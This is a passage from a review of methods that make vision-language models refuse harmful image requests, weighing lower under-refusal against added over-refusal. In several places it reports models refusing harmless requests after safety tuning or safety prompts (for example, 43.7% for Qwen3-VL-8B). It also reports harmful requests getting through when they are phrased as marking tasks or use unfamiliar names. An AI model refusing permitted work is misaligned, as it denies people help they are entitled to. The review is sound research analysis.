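The starting rates need some caution because LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.4% of harmful image requests before treatment in this experiment, but only 0.62% in the same paper's comparison of text and images. This experiment used 772 of the comparison's 972 requests, but the choice of subset can't explain the difference, since the model refused about 196 of the 772 here and only about six of the full 972 in the comparison. The experiments must have differed in how they ran the model or counted refusals.

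The increase in refusals also overstates the reduction in harm. Before MMAligner was applied, Qwen2.5-VL refused 36.5% of the requests, but a safety classifier rated 86.0% of its answers harmless. MMAligner raised both figures to 100%. At most 14 points of the 63.5-point rise in refusals came from replacing answers the classifier had rated harmful. The rest came from replacing answers it had rated harmless, some of which may have been safe and useful.

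Scores on two general ability tests fell by an average of about 1.1% and 1.6%. These tests would detect a model that refused ordinary questions about pictures, but they are less suited to detecting refusals of harmless requests that look alarming. There is no before-and-after figure for those refusals. This matters because safety tuning can cause severe over-refusal, as VLGuard tuning did in a Qwen model. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, a rival method also refused nearly every harmful request, but it refused ordinary requests too, which badly damaged general ability.

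Two of their experiments are particularly informative about the cause:

- They pushed 50 harmless image requests per model towards refusal by the distance *τ*, and the models refused 68% to 92% of them. A push of the same size in the opposite direction or at right angles produced at most 18%.
- They trained only the connector and left the backbone unchanged. Average refusals on MM-SafetyBench rose from 38.1% to 70.8%, though general ability fell by about 10%.

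The first experiment shows that the text refusal direction still controls refusals when a picture is present. The second shows that the original backbone can refuse many more image requests if it receives the pictures in a different form. Both support the view that the ability to refuse survives visual training. But the second experiment doesn't prove that the connector had been misrepresenting harmful pictures, because the connector may simply have learned to send a signal that triggers refusals.

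### Transferring a warning signal from text

Xiao and colleagues target an earlier step, where the model should detect that a request calls for caution. In their pilot study, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the image. Their method, safety-awareness representation transfer, takes the average activation for harmful text requests that the model refuses and subtracts the average for risky image requests that it fails to refuse.

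They compute this direction at every layer and add each version to both risky and harmless image requests. They then choose the layer with the largest value of

*G* = rise in refusal score for risky requests − rise for harmless requests

This criterion favours layers just before the ones that most directly produce refusals. At layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, the added direction affected risky requests much more than harmless ones. In the later layers, it tended to push both towards refusal.

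The researchers then train the chosen direction while keeping the model's weights frozen. The trained direction must affect later layers and the refusal score at least as strongly as the original on risky requests, and it should change later layers and the model's output as little as possible on harmless ones.

Every request receives the same added vector, so all refusal scores shift equally at the chosen layer. Any selectivity has to arise in the later layers, whose response to the vector depends on what else the activation contains. A direction that works this way would suggest that the model represents the danger in the picture but fails to connect it with refusing. That would fit the failures in which the model recognised a gun and gave advice about it anyway.

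Xiao and colleagues report that their method improves safety on several benchmarks and preserves general usefulness. The layer-by-layer results support their explanation of how the method works, but these results measure changes in a refusal score, not how many people the model would wrongly refuse.

### Marking something in a picture

A model can also become less safe when the form of the answer changes. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, the same models refused harmful requests less often when asked to give the coordinates of something in a picture than when asked a question about it.

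A person could use the location a model marks in an image to do harm. Marking "the person who looks like a criminal" in a picture of a crowd, for instance, applies a stereotype to a particular person. Unlike a written answer, a pair of coordinates gives the model no obvious place to object, so safety training that consists mainly of conversations may not carry over well to marking tasks.

A safety prompt raised refusals of harmful marking requests less than fine-tuning did, and the prompt also made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse 43.7% of harmless questions.

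Fine-tuning raised the refusal rate for harmful marking requests from 4.9% to 68.9% in a subject area absent from the training data, but almost a third of those requests still succeeded. In the areas the training covered, the models refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests.

The 5.3% figure also captures only some of the side effects, because it comes from requests similar to the training examples. On MOSSBench, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmless requests rose by about nine points. Over-refusal was much worse when the researchers left out either the safety examples in question form or the harmless examples.

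These experiments point to gaps in what safety training covers. The picture is present both when the model refuses a question and when it marks the picture, so a shift caused by the picture can't fully explain the difference. The success of fine-tuning suggests developers need to train models on both refusals and harmless examples for each kind of output.

### Both errors, before and after

In the table, under-refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, except for ReGap, where it is the share of unsafe answers. A dash marks a missing figure. The tests differ in difficulty and in how they count refusals, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

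| Method and model | Test | Under-refusal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGap, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Seven sets of harmful requests | 50.4% → 44.8% | – |
| MARS, Qwen3-VL 8B | Captioning | 85.8% → 21.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| MARS, InternVL 3.5 8B | Captioning | 88.8% → 29.6% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
| MMAligner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 63.5% → 0.0% | – |
| Safety-awareness transfer | Several benchmarks | – | – |
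| Fine-tuning for marking tasks | Harmful requests in a new area, harmless ones in familiar areas | 95.1% → 31.1% | – → at most 5.3% |
| Fine-tuning for marking tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B | MOSSBench | – | 15.3% → 24.7% |
| Safety prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B | Harmless questions about pictures | – | 0.0% → 43.7% |

Only the MARS rows report both under-refusal and over-refusal on the same task, before and after MARS was applied. Under-refusal fell by about 60 points in both models, while over-refusal rose by 10 points in InternVL 3.5 and 2 points in the other model. Which error matters more depends on how many requests are harmful. If 1 in 100 were harmful, InternVL 3.5 with MARS would refuse about 59 more harmful requests and 970 more harmless ones out of every 10,000 requests.

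### Image generators

None of these results comes from an image generator. ReGap, MARS, MMAligner and safety-awareness transfer were all tested on models that answer in text, and the models in the marking study return coordinates.

These methods wouldn't transfer easily to image generators. MARS and MMAligner make a written refusal more likely, but a diffusion generator can't write one. In Qwen-Image, the drawing network would still draw something even if a push towards refusal changed the summary it receives from the frozen Qwen2.5-VL. Developers could perhaps train the network to respond to such a summary with a harmless picture. A unified model that can respond with either text or an image seems a better candidate, but Aerni and colleagues' experiment with Janus-Pro shows that refusals may not extend to requests that use an unfamiliar name for the same thing.

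The remedies with published results for image generators are mostly the safe completions and better filters described earlier. Safe completions in ChatGPT Images 2.0 had little effect on how many forbidden pictures got past the filters. OpenAI had a clearer success with the DALL·E 3 classifier for sexual content, cutting its false alarms by more than half while still catching almost as many forbidden pictures.
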